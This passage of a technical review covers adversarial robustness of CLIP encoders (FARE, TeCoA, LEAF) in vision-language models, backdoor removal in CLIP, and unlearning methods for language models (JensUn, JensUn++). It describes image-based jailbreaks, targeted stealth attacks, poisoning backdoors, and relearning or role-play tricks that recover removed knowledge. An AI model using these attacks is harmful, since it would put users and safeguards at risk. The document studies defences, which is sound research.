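FARE-4's main advantage over TeCoA-4 is that it preserves more of the model's performance on clean images, where it scores 9.8 points higher. Under attack at 4/255, it leads by only 2.3 points.

TeCoA does better than FARE in some tests. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, LLaVA answered 31.7% correctly under attack at 4/255 with TeCoA-4 and 30.5% with FARE-4. TeCoA-4 also classified more attacked ImageNet pictures correctly (44.3% against 33.3%), as one would expect of a method that trains with ImageNet's labels. On 13 other classification datasets under attack at 4/255, FARE-4 averaged 32.4% and TeCoA-4 averaged 31.9%. For the versions trained at 2/255, the averages were 27.0% for TeCoA and 20.5% for FARE.

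FARE also depends on ImageNet to some extent, even though it doesn't use the labels. Its training preserved CLIP's embeddings on everyday photographs, but evidently not on satellite images. On EuroSAT, which consists of satellite images in ten classes, clean accuracy fell from 62.6% with the original CLIP to 18.3% with FARE-4, below TeCoA-4's 22.5%.

Schlarmann and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, in which an altered picture makes the model comply with harmful requests. Both robust encoders greatly reduced the effect of these attacks, even at radii well above those used in training. They did not make LLaVA safer when there was no attack, and the researchers call the test preliminary because stronger attacks may exist. In a hallucination test, LLaVA more often reported objects that were not in the picture when it used a robust encoder instead of the original one, though FARE caused fewer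 of these errors than TeCoA.

### How far the protection goes

In the abstract, Schlarmann and colleagues write that stealth attacks on users are "no longer possible" once the robust encoder replaces the original. Their evidence is a test with six target texts and 25 images for each. They ran APGD for 10,000 steps and counted a success only if LLaVA's output contained the exact target text. A 500-step attack was much less successful.

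With the original encoder, all 150 attacks succeeded at both 2/255 and 4/255. With FARE-4, none succeeded at either radius. With FARE-2, none succeeded at 2/255 and three of 150 succeeded at 4/255. These are strong results, though zero successes in 150 attacks are still compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. A near miss, such as a caption that gave the same false message in other words, would have counted as a failed attack.

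Untargeted attacks, which aim only to make the answers worse, still work. At 4/255, they reduced the scores of LLaVA with FARE-4 from 102.4 to 40.9 on COCO captions and from 68.3% to 30.5% on VQAv2. These attacks can be as hard to see as targeted ones, and a wrong answer can harm a user even if the attacker did not choose its wording.

Targeted attacks also succeed again at larger radii. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) retrained FARE-4 for 336 by 336 pixel images and attacked LLaVA-1.5 with three target captions on 25 images. The encoder gave partial protection at lower radii, but at 8/255 the attacks again largely succeeded. Changes of that size are easier to notice, and Schlarmann and colleagues think an attentive user could already notice changes of 4/255. The claim in the abstract is therefore well supported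 for attacks of up to 4/255 that make LLaVA output an exact text, but too broad for stealth attacks in general.

### Robust CLIP as a measure of image similarity

Software that searches for copied images or filters out unsafe ones needs a measure of how similar two pictures look, often the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether robust encoders provide a better measure. Croce, Schlarmann and Singh contributed equally to the paper, which appeared at SaTML 2025, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

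They used datasets in which people had picked which of two images was more similar to a reference image. A measure's choice is correct when it matches the one people made. The attacker may alter the reference image. The table shows the share of correct choices for a CLIP model with a ConvNeXt-B image encoder on NIGHTS, a dataset of synthetic images that differ in features such as pose, colour and number of objects.

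| Encoder | Clean | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| After FARE | 90.6% | 74.3% |
| After TeCoA | 92.3% | 81.9% |

Adversarial training also improved the results on clean images, which is unusual. The same happened with every architecture tested and on a second dataset, BAPPS, although robustness on BAPPS was much lower (19.0% for FARE and 26.8% for TeCoA). Croce and colleagues suspect that adversarial training suppresses features that people do not use when they compare images. TeCoA's lead over FARE fits this explanation, because FARE is trained to stay close to the original embedding, which is a worse measure of image similarity.

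FARE did better at recognising unsafe images. The detector gave each picture the label of the most similar of 1,500 labelled examples. The attacker knew the encoder but not the examples, and tried to make unsafe pictures look safe with changes of up to 8/255. With the original CLIP, the share of unsafe pictures that the detector recognised fell from 91.6% to 4.2% under attack. With FARE it fell from 92.2% to 75.0%, and with TeCoA from 79.0% to 70.4%. A filter based on FARE would therefore work about as well as a CLIP filter on ordinary pictures and much better on manipulated ones. With FARE, 18.6% of the attacked unsafe pictures still passed as safe, and the detector put the other missed ones in an intermediate class.

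### LEAF, a robust text encoder

FARE protects only the image side of CLIP. *Robustness in Both Domains*, presented in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, extended it to the text encoder, where a typing error can be enough to shift an embedding. Elias Abad Rocamora of EPFL in Lausanne led the work, with Schlarmann and Singh among the co-authors.

Their method, LEAF, uses the same loss as FARE but replaces the altered image with an altered sentence. In training, the attack is limited to a Levenshtein distance of one, which means it can insert, delete or replace a single character. An attack can't change letters in small steps along a gradient, so LEAF tries random edits instead. It tries a space at each of 50 random positions and keeps the position that shifts the embedding most. Then it tries 50 random characters there and keeps the most damaging one. Attacking a batch of 128 sentences takes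 about 3 seconds, compared with 15 for the faster version of an earlier attack, and the resulting robustness is nearly the same.

Changing one letter can also turn a word into a different word, and then the embedding should change. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore excluded changes that create new English words. When they allowed such changes, clean ImageNet accuracy fell from 74.7% to 65.5%.

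The main test combined the new text encoder with the FARE image encoder. Accuracy in sorting news articles by topic rose from 44.5% to 63.2% under a one-character attack. ImageNet accuracy fell slightly, from 74.7% to 72.6% on clean images and from 47.6% to 46.0% under attack at 2/255. When an attacker changed two characters of an image search query, the robust encoders ranked the correct picture first in 40.2% of searches, up from 30.7%. LEAF also kept images generated by SDXL closer to the original caption when the prompt contained such changes.

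For the same paper, the researchers applied FARE to two larger CLIP models, which reached 48.4% and 41.8% accuracy on attacked ImageNet images at a perturbation size of 2/255. They did not test attacks that alter an image and its text together, which could still work because they trained the image and text encoders separately.

They also found that robust text embeddings are easier to turn back into text. With the smallest of the three models they tried, they recovered 46.4% of a caption's words from its embedding, compared with 34.4% with the original encoder. They consider this a gain in interpretability, but it could be a drawback for anyone who stores embeddings of private text.

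### Tests and successors from other groups

FARE soon became a standard baseline, and several groups tried to improve its loss. In *Sim-CLIP*, Hossain and Imteaj (2024) argued that squared distance is a poor measure in high-dimensional spaces, and instead maximised the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the clean and altered images. Because both embeddings come from the model being trained, it could reach perfect similarity by giving every image the same embedding. To prevent this, they held one embedding constant while adjusting the other, then swapped the roles.

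One of their criticisms, that squared distance favours similarity between pixels, does not apply to FARE, which measures squared distance between embeddings. Their loss also brings back the problem that Schlarmann and colleagues saw in TeCoA, because it does not constrain the embedding's length.

In Hossain and Imteaj's tests with LLaVA on COCO captions, Sim-CLIP scored 90.3 under attack at 4/255 and FARE-4 scored 83.5. Schlarmann and colleagues had measured only 40.9 for FARE-4 on the same dataset at the same radius, so Hossain and Imteaj probably used a weaker attack. The clean scores differ too (119.4 against 102.4), which suggests other differences in the set-up. Sim-CLIP's reported advantage does not seem to replicate. When Malik and colleagues retrained both encoders and tested them under the same conditions, FARE-4 scored higher on average. Under a single APGD attack at 4/255, it scored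 55.0 on captions and 30.9 on questions, compared with 49.4 and 28.0 for Sim-CLIP.

Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025) brought text back into the training in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*. Their method, QT-AFT, uses another model to write a detailed caption for each training image. The attack then pushes the image's embedding away from both the caption and the original embedding. Over 16 datasets not used in training, average robust accuracy was more than three points higher than FARE's, and clean accuracy was 51.6% compared with 50.3%. Their measurements also support the first objection to TeCoA. TeCoA's training attacks reduced an image's similarity to its class label from 0.285 to 0.120, but reduced its similarity to the full caption only from 0.313 to 0.203. FARE's attacks reduced similarity to the caption to 0.157, and QT-AFT's reduced it to 0.091. FARE therefore covers more of an image's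 content than TeCoA does, and QT-AFT covers more still by using captions.

A July 2026 successor improved only slightly on FARE. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* reports average gains of 1.8 CIDEr points on captioning and 1.4 percentage points on question answering for LLaVA under attack at 8/255. In the same comparison, TeCoA scored 0.8 points higher than FARE on question answering but much lower on captioning.

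Malik and colleagues got much larger gains by dropping the requirement that the new encoder imitate CLIP. They trained LLaVA to work with an encoder that had been adversarially trained on a very large collection of captioned web images. Under their strongest attack at 8/255, this model scored 41.6 on captions and 25.9 on questions, compared with 13.0 and 14.2 for FARE-4. The new model also did better on clean images.

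They conclude that staying close to CLIP's embedding limits how robust an encoder can become. This is plausible, but their encoder also saw far more data during adversarial training, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. FARE still takes less compute for someone who already has a finished model and does not want to retrain it.

Another of their experiments supports the idea behind FARE. When they trained LLaVA on attacked images while keeping the ordinary CLIP encoder, performance on clean images fell sharply and robustness under the strongest attack was zero. The same kind of training helped once the encoder was robust. They also found a defence for the ordinary encoder that takes very little computation: adding random noise to each image before the model processes it. This brought LLaVA close to the level of the robust models, even when the attacker allowed for noise, but it does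 not protect against attackers who know the whole system and adapt to it.

The evidence for FARE inside vision-language models comes mainly from LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, both released in 2023, so it does not show how well the method would work in current models. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) compares FARE encoders with newer models such as SigLIP2 and PaLiGemma2 but does not test FARE inside them. Some newer models also cannot use a robust CLIP encoder as a replacement, because their developers trained the image encoder further together with the language model. For these, Schlarmann and colleagues suggest applying FARE to the model's own encoder after all other training is finished. The FARE loss requires only an encoder and some images, and Croce and colleagues have used it on DINO, an image encoder with no matching text encoder.

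## Backdoor removal, compositional understanding and unlearning, 2024 to 2026

### Repairing CLIP

FARE keeps a new encoder close to the original, which only makes sense if the original is sound. In *Perturb and Recover* (2024), which dblp lists as a preprint, Singh, Croce and Hein dealt with CLIP models that contain a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour planted through the training data and activated by a particular trigger in the image. CLIP is an easy target because its training pairs come from the web. Training a clean replacement from scratch is expensive.

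Their method, PAR, fine-tunes the suspect model using a loss with two opposing parts. One pushes the embeddings away from those of the poisoned model, which disrupts what the model has learned about the trigger. The other is CLIP's ordinary training loss, which brings matching images and captions back together. The researchers found that earlier cleaning methods often failed against simple, regular triggers. PAR removed these backdoors while keeping good accuracy on normal images, and it also worked with synthetic image-caption pairs.

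Another idea is to make the model unlearn the poisoned examples. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested several practical unlearning methods in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* and found that they did not remove the effects of the poisoning.

*Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Peleg, Singh and Hein, 2025) addresses CLIP's frequent failure to distinguish phrases such as "a black dog and a white cat" and "a white dog and a black cat". CLIP captures which words occur but not how they belong together. The paper's method, CLIC, joins two training images and their captions, then makes a wrong caption by swapping words between the two. It trains the model to favor the correct caption over the wrong one. Training also includes correct captions in a different order, so that the model doesn't treat every change of wording as a change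 of meaning. On the SugarCrepe++ benchmark, earlier methods had mostly made CLIP more sensitive to wording, while CLIC also improved its grasp of meaning. CLIC improved image retrieval too, which the earlier methods had often made worse.

### The two losses of JensUn

Singh turned to language models in *Unlearning That Lasts*, first posted in September 2025. Developers may want to remove private data or dangerous knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. They collect questions about this information in a forget set, and questions about related information the model should keep in a retain set.

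GradDiff, a standard unlearning method, lowers the probability of the correct answers in the forget set and trains normally on the retain set. Its forget loss, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability, has no lower limit. Reducing that probability from one in a thousand to one in a million therefore still lowers the loss, even though the model has already stopped giving the answer. Because training keeps pushing the probability down without specifying what the model should write instead, the model often produces gibberish.

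JensUn, the method of Singh and colleagues, trains the model to give a fixed refusal, "No idea". Its two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_F=\frac{1}{N_F}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_F}\sum_t \mathrm{JSD}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,r_{<t})\,\|\,\delta_{r_t}\big),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_R=\frac{1}{N_R}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_R}\sum_t \mathrm{JSD}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big).$$

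A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and $p_\theta$ is its probability distribution over the next token. In the forget loss, $r$ is the refusal and $\delta_{r_t}$ is the distribution that puts all the probability on the refusal's next token. In the retain loss, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the distribution of the original, frozen model. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses.

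The retain loss trains the model to reproduce the original model's behavior, including its mistakes. GradDiff instead trains on the correct answers to the retain questions, so it can raise accuracy on them above the original model's while changing the model a good deal elsewhere.

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which also serves in the group's segmentation attack. To compare distributions $P$ and $Q$, it takes their average $M$ and measures how far each is from it:

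$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\|Q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\|M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\|M).$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is a more common measure of the difference between two distributions than JSD. It has no upper bound, while JSD is at most $\log 2$ (about 0.69) per token.

### Why a gentler start helps

A simpler version of the method would use KL in both losses. Lemma 1 in the paper compares the gradients of the two forget losses with respect to the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. If $q$ is the current probability of the refusal token, the sums of the absolute gradient values are

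$$\|\nabla\mathrm{KL}\|_1=2(1-q),\qquad \|\nabla\mathrm{JSD}\|_1=(1-q)\,q\,\log\frac{1+q}{q}.$$

The KL gradient is $q-1$ for the refusal token, as it was for the correct class under cross-entropy in segmentation. For every other token, it is that token's current probability, and these probabilities add up to $1-q$.

Before unlearning, a model asked when the Challenger broke apart is unlikely to begin its answer with "No". If the probability of "No" is $q=0.01$, the KL gradient has size $2\times0.99=1.98$, close to its maximum of 2. The JSD gradient has size $0.99\times0.01\times\log 101$, or about 0.046, which is 43 times smaller. The JSD gradient grows as the refusal becomes more likely, peaks at about 0.31 when $q$ is near one third, and then shrinks.

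This matters because the retain loss has no effect at the start of unlearning. The model is still identical to the original, so the retain loss and its gradient are both zero, and the loss can only pull the model back once it has moved. With KL, the forget loss has its largest gradient at this point, so the model may be considerably damaged before the retain loss takes effect. With JSD, the gradients of both losses start small.

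The balance between the two losses is a better explanation than the small size of the gradient itself. Singh and colleagues train with AdamW, which rescales its updates according to recent gradient sizes, so a gradient 43 times smaller does not make the steps 43 times smaller. But when both losses contribute, a smaller forget gradient gives the retain loss more influence on the direction of each step.

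In their experiments, the model's knowledge of related topics still dips during the first 50 steps. The forget-set answers are gone after about 100 steps, and accuracy on the retain set returns to its original level by about step 175. Stopping at about step 100 would therefore give a worse model.

### Testing whether a fact is gone

Many unlearning studies measure forgetting by word overlap with the correct answer, usually with the ROUGE score. Singh and colleagues show that this score can be badly wrong for short facts. If the reference is "The capital of France is Paris", the correct answer "Of France, Paris is the capital" scores 0.17, while the wrong answer "The capital of France is Marseille" scores 0.83.

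They replaced ROUGE with a language model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Given the question, the correct answer and the tested model's answer, it decides whether the tested model's answer contains the fact. If a model refuses but still reveals the answer, the judge counts the fact as known. Six people checked 360 of these decisions and mostly agreed with them, and using a newer judge changed the results by at most one percentage point.

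A model may also fail on one wording of a question but answer another. The researchers therefore used three language models to write 15 paraphrases of each forget question, and also asked the questions with unrelated retain-set questions in front as context. A fact counts as forgotten only if no version gets the model to state it, much as an image counts as robust under AutoAttack only if every attack fails. Compared with asking each question once, this raised the measured share of remembered facts by up to 43 points.

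The new evaluation also changed results on RWKU, an existing benchmark for forgetting famous people. A model unlearned with GradDiff answered no questions correctly in RWKU's own question-answering test, but still answered 22.1% correctly under the new evaluation.

For their main tests, the researchers built a dataset now called LPF, for "less prominent facts". It has 100 forget questions on five historical subjects (the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, the Cod Wars, the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa and the Battle of Talas) and 400 retain questions on related subjects such as Apollo 11. They chose facts that models know from ordinary training but are not famous, because real deletion requests would often concern people who are not public figures. They also avoided yes-or-no questions, which a model can get right by guessing, especially with 15 tries.

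### Results on small language models

The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model, after 60 epochs of training without paraphrases. NPO is similar to GradDiff but gentler, and measures the probability of the unwanted answer relative to its probability under the original model. RMU scrambles the model's internal activations on the forget set. The win rate compares the unlearned model's answers to 100 general instructions with the original model's. Ties count as half a win, so 0.5 means equal quality.

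| Method | Learning rate | Forget accuracy, worst case | Retain accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 76% | 52.6% | 0.50 |
| JensUn | $1\times10^{-5}$ | 0% | 49.2% | 0.48 |
| GradDiff | $1\times10^{-5}$ | 0% | 58.9% | 0.21 |
| KL in both losses | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 1% | 22.1% | 0.35 |
| NPO | $9\times10^{-6}$ | 3% | 16.4% | 0.12 |
| RMU | $7\times10^{-5}$ | 12% | 46.9% | 0.38 |

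JensUn and GradDiff forget equally well at the same learning rate, but only JensUn leaves a model that still answers normally. With 100 instructions, JensUn's score of 0.48 is indistinguishable from 0.5, while GradDiff's 0.21 is clearly worse. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, are nearly the same (58.6% for JensUn and 58.4% for GradDiff) because the test only checks which option the model finds most likely and doesn't require it to write a sentence. The results for the KL version support the argument about gradients, since the model lost more than half of its accuracy on related knowledge even at less than a third of JensUn's learning rate.

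The retain accuracies in this table overstate how much knowledge GradDiff preserves, since they were measured on questions it had trained on. An earlier version of the paper also used such questions for its main results. In that version, the SimNPO method reached 84.2% on the retain set, far above the original model's 52.6%. The most important change in the November 2026 version is that it measures retain accuracy on 100 questions kept out of training. SimNPO scores 50.4% on these questions, below the original model's 60.1%, and GradDiff falls from 63.8% to 46.8%. JensUn reaches 56.0%, so it also loses some related knowledge, though less than most of its competitors. The dataset, previously called LKF ("lesser-known facts"), also has a new name. The NeurIPS website lists the paper for 2025 but does not specify whether it was in the main conference or a workshop.

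JensUn gave similar results on two other models. On Phi-3 Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, it left 3% of the facts, slightly more than GradDiff (2%) and NPO (1%), but its win rate was 0.51, compared with 0.33 for GradDiff and 0.31 for NPO. On Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model in the study, it reduced forget accuracy from 84% to 1%.

Making a model forget whole people is harder than making it forget historical facts. When Singh and colleagues made Phi-3 forget ten celebrities from the RWKU benchmark, accuracy on questions about them fell from 78.6% to 6.1%, but accuracy on neighbouring subjects also fell, from 60.8% to 42.4%. They attribute the second drop partly to a retain set that differed from the test data. With 20 celebrities and the same settings, accuracy on questions about them was still 16.9% after unlearning. The term "utility-preserving" in the paper's title therefore describes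 the results on historical facts better than those on celebrities.

### How far "almost irreversible" holds

After unlearning, a language model may still contain knowledge that it no longer outputs. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2025), Hu, Fu and colleagues showed that training such a model on a small amount of loosely related text can bring the knowledge back. In one example, training on public medical articles made a model output harmful information again. This is called benign relearning because the new training data do not contain the forgotten facts.

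Singh and colleagues tested their models in the same way, training them for 600 steps on 200 general-knowledge questions about subjects such as geography and biology. Each cell gives worst-case forget accuracy before and after relearning, with the win rate before relearning in brackets.

| Method | 200 unlearning steps | 1,000 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| JensUn | 0% → 27% (0.44) | 1% → 14% (0.46) | 1% → 8% (0.39) |
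| GradDiff | 2% → 51% (0.18) | 0% → 1% (0.03) | 0% → 0% (0.03) |
| NPO | 6% → 8% (0.20) | 14% → 24% (0.32) | 10% → 26% (0.15) |

After the standard 200 steps, JensUn's forgetting was far from irreversible. The original model knew 76% of the facts, and training on unrelated questions restored more than a third of that knowledge. NPO resisted relearning better at this length but left a much worse model. JensUn's forgetting was nearly irreversible, as the paper's title claims, only in the longest run of 2,000 steps, where 8% came back and the quality of ordinary answers had begun to fall. GradDiff resisted relearning completely after 2,000 steps, but only because the model was broken. Singh and colleagues suspect that longer unlearning helps by moving the model further from its original state.

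They also gave the attacker some of the forgotten facts. After 200 steps of training on two of the five LPF subjects, the model answered 3 of 60 questions on the other three, and after 1,000 steps it answered 9. Within the Salem subject, training on ten questions brought back the answer to one of the other ten. They conclude that an attacker recovers little beyond the facts supplied. That is fair for these runs, but 9 of 60 is 15%, which is not negligible, and the figure was still rising with more training. The Salem test also had only ten held-out questions.

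Quantization can also undo unlearning. It stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, and the rounding can erase the small changes that unlearning made. A model unlearned with JensUn for 400 steps still had 0% forget accuracy at both 8-bit and 4-bit precision.

Other studies give reason for caution. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues used image classifiers so that they could control exactly which examples the model had seen. Accuracy on the forgotten examples rose from about 50% to nearly 100% after fine-tuning on the retain set alone. In *One-Point Contraction*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2025) examined 14 unlearning methods on two small image datasets and argue that a classifier's outputs are not enough to judge whether it has forgotten. In *Anatomy of Unlearning*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) compared facts from a language model's original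 training with facts added by later fine-tuning. They found that directly unlearning facts from the original training, as JensUn attempts to do, remains unstable and prone to relearning or wider damage. Training the model further on the forget data before unlearning made forgetting smoother and preserved 10 to 50% more of its other knowledge.

None of these results tests JensUn, and two concern image classifiers. But the evidence for JensUn comes from the model's output, before and after further training or quantization, so it can't rule out that traces of the facts remain inside the model. Measured forget accuracy is a lower limit on what the model still knows, because a better way of asking can only raise it, just as a stronger attack can only lower measured robust accuracy.

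### Better questions and proper refusals

Singh and his co-authors soon found better ways of asking. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, a July paper too recent for dblp's record of October 2025, criticise the earlier dataset for testing only paraphrases of the training questions. Their new one, SUITE, covers four subjects with 25 facts each and asks about every fact in three ways:

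- A direct question names the subject ("How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?").
- A reverse question gives the fact and asks for the subject.
- An indirect question avoids the name, for example by asking about the disaster of January 1986. These appear only in the test, never in training.

They trained models on data designed like the 2025 dataset, with direct questions on the Challenger disaster. With RMU, models appeared to retain only 4% of the facts when asked directly. Adding indirect questions raised this to 80%, and adding reverse questions raised it to 100%. With JensUn, models retained 0% on direct and indirect questions and 12% (three of 25 facts) on reverse questions.

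The JensUn model had also forgotten too much. The original model answered 44% of questions about the space shuttle Challenger that had nothing to do with the disaster, such as the year of its first flight. After JensUn, it answered none. All the other methods also removed most or all of this knowledge. When asked which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger", the JensUn model wrote that the word has no double "l". The 2025 retain set could not reveal this loss because its questions were about other space missions, not the shuttle itself. In the November 2026 revision of the JensUn paper, Singh and colleagues report that refusals and repeated refusal words make up only 4.2% of answers on that retain set, but this again tests only neighbouring subjects.

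Much of the trouble came from the training data. When Peleg and colleagues used JensUn to train a model on SUITE, which includes questions about the Challenger shuttle and about unrelated things with the same name, the model recalled none of the Challenger facts on any type of question. Its average retain accuracy was 49.1%, compared with 51.1% for the original model.

Removing all four subjects one after another was the harder test, since training on a new subject can revive an old one. On Llama-3.2-3B, JensUn reduced worst-case forget accuracy from 95% to 14%, and 77% of the model's answers to forget questions were gibberish. Typically the model began with "No idea" and then kept writing. The 2025 paper suggests that developers could filter such output, but a model that produces gibberish whenever a forgotten subject comes up also reveals what it was made to forget.

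The new method, JensUn++, keeps the Jensen-Shannon divergence but changes how the model learns to refuse. It trains the model on refusals such as "I am unable to verify this information," taken from the model's own replies to questions about things that do not exist. Some training answers begin with part of the true answer, and the model learns to stop and refuse from there. The first token gets half of the total weight in the loss because a wrong first token affects everything that follows.

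JensUn++ also rescales the forget gradient during training to match the retain gradient. Peleg and colleagues explain that the forget gradient otherwise dominates early and fades later. This qualifies the 2025 paper's argument, because the Jensen-Shannon divergence reduces the imbalance at the start but evidently does not remove it.

In the same four-subject test, JensUn++ left 3% of the facts and produced no gibberish. Asking in French or Spanish, role-playing and other tricks to get around the refusal did not raise that percentage. On Ministral 3B, JensUn++ left slightly fewer facts than JensUn (3% compared with 4%), but gibberish again fell from 73% to zero. Performance on knowledge closest to the forgotten subjects still fell by 2.7 to 9.4 points across the three models tested, the largest of which has nine billion parameters. When the researchers removed all four subjects at once and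 then retrained the models on the retain questions, JensUn++ had the lowest forget accuracy of any method compared, on every model.
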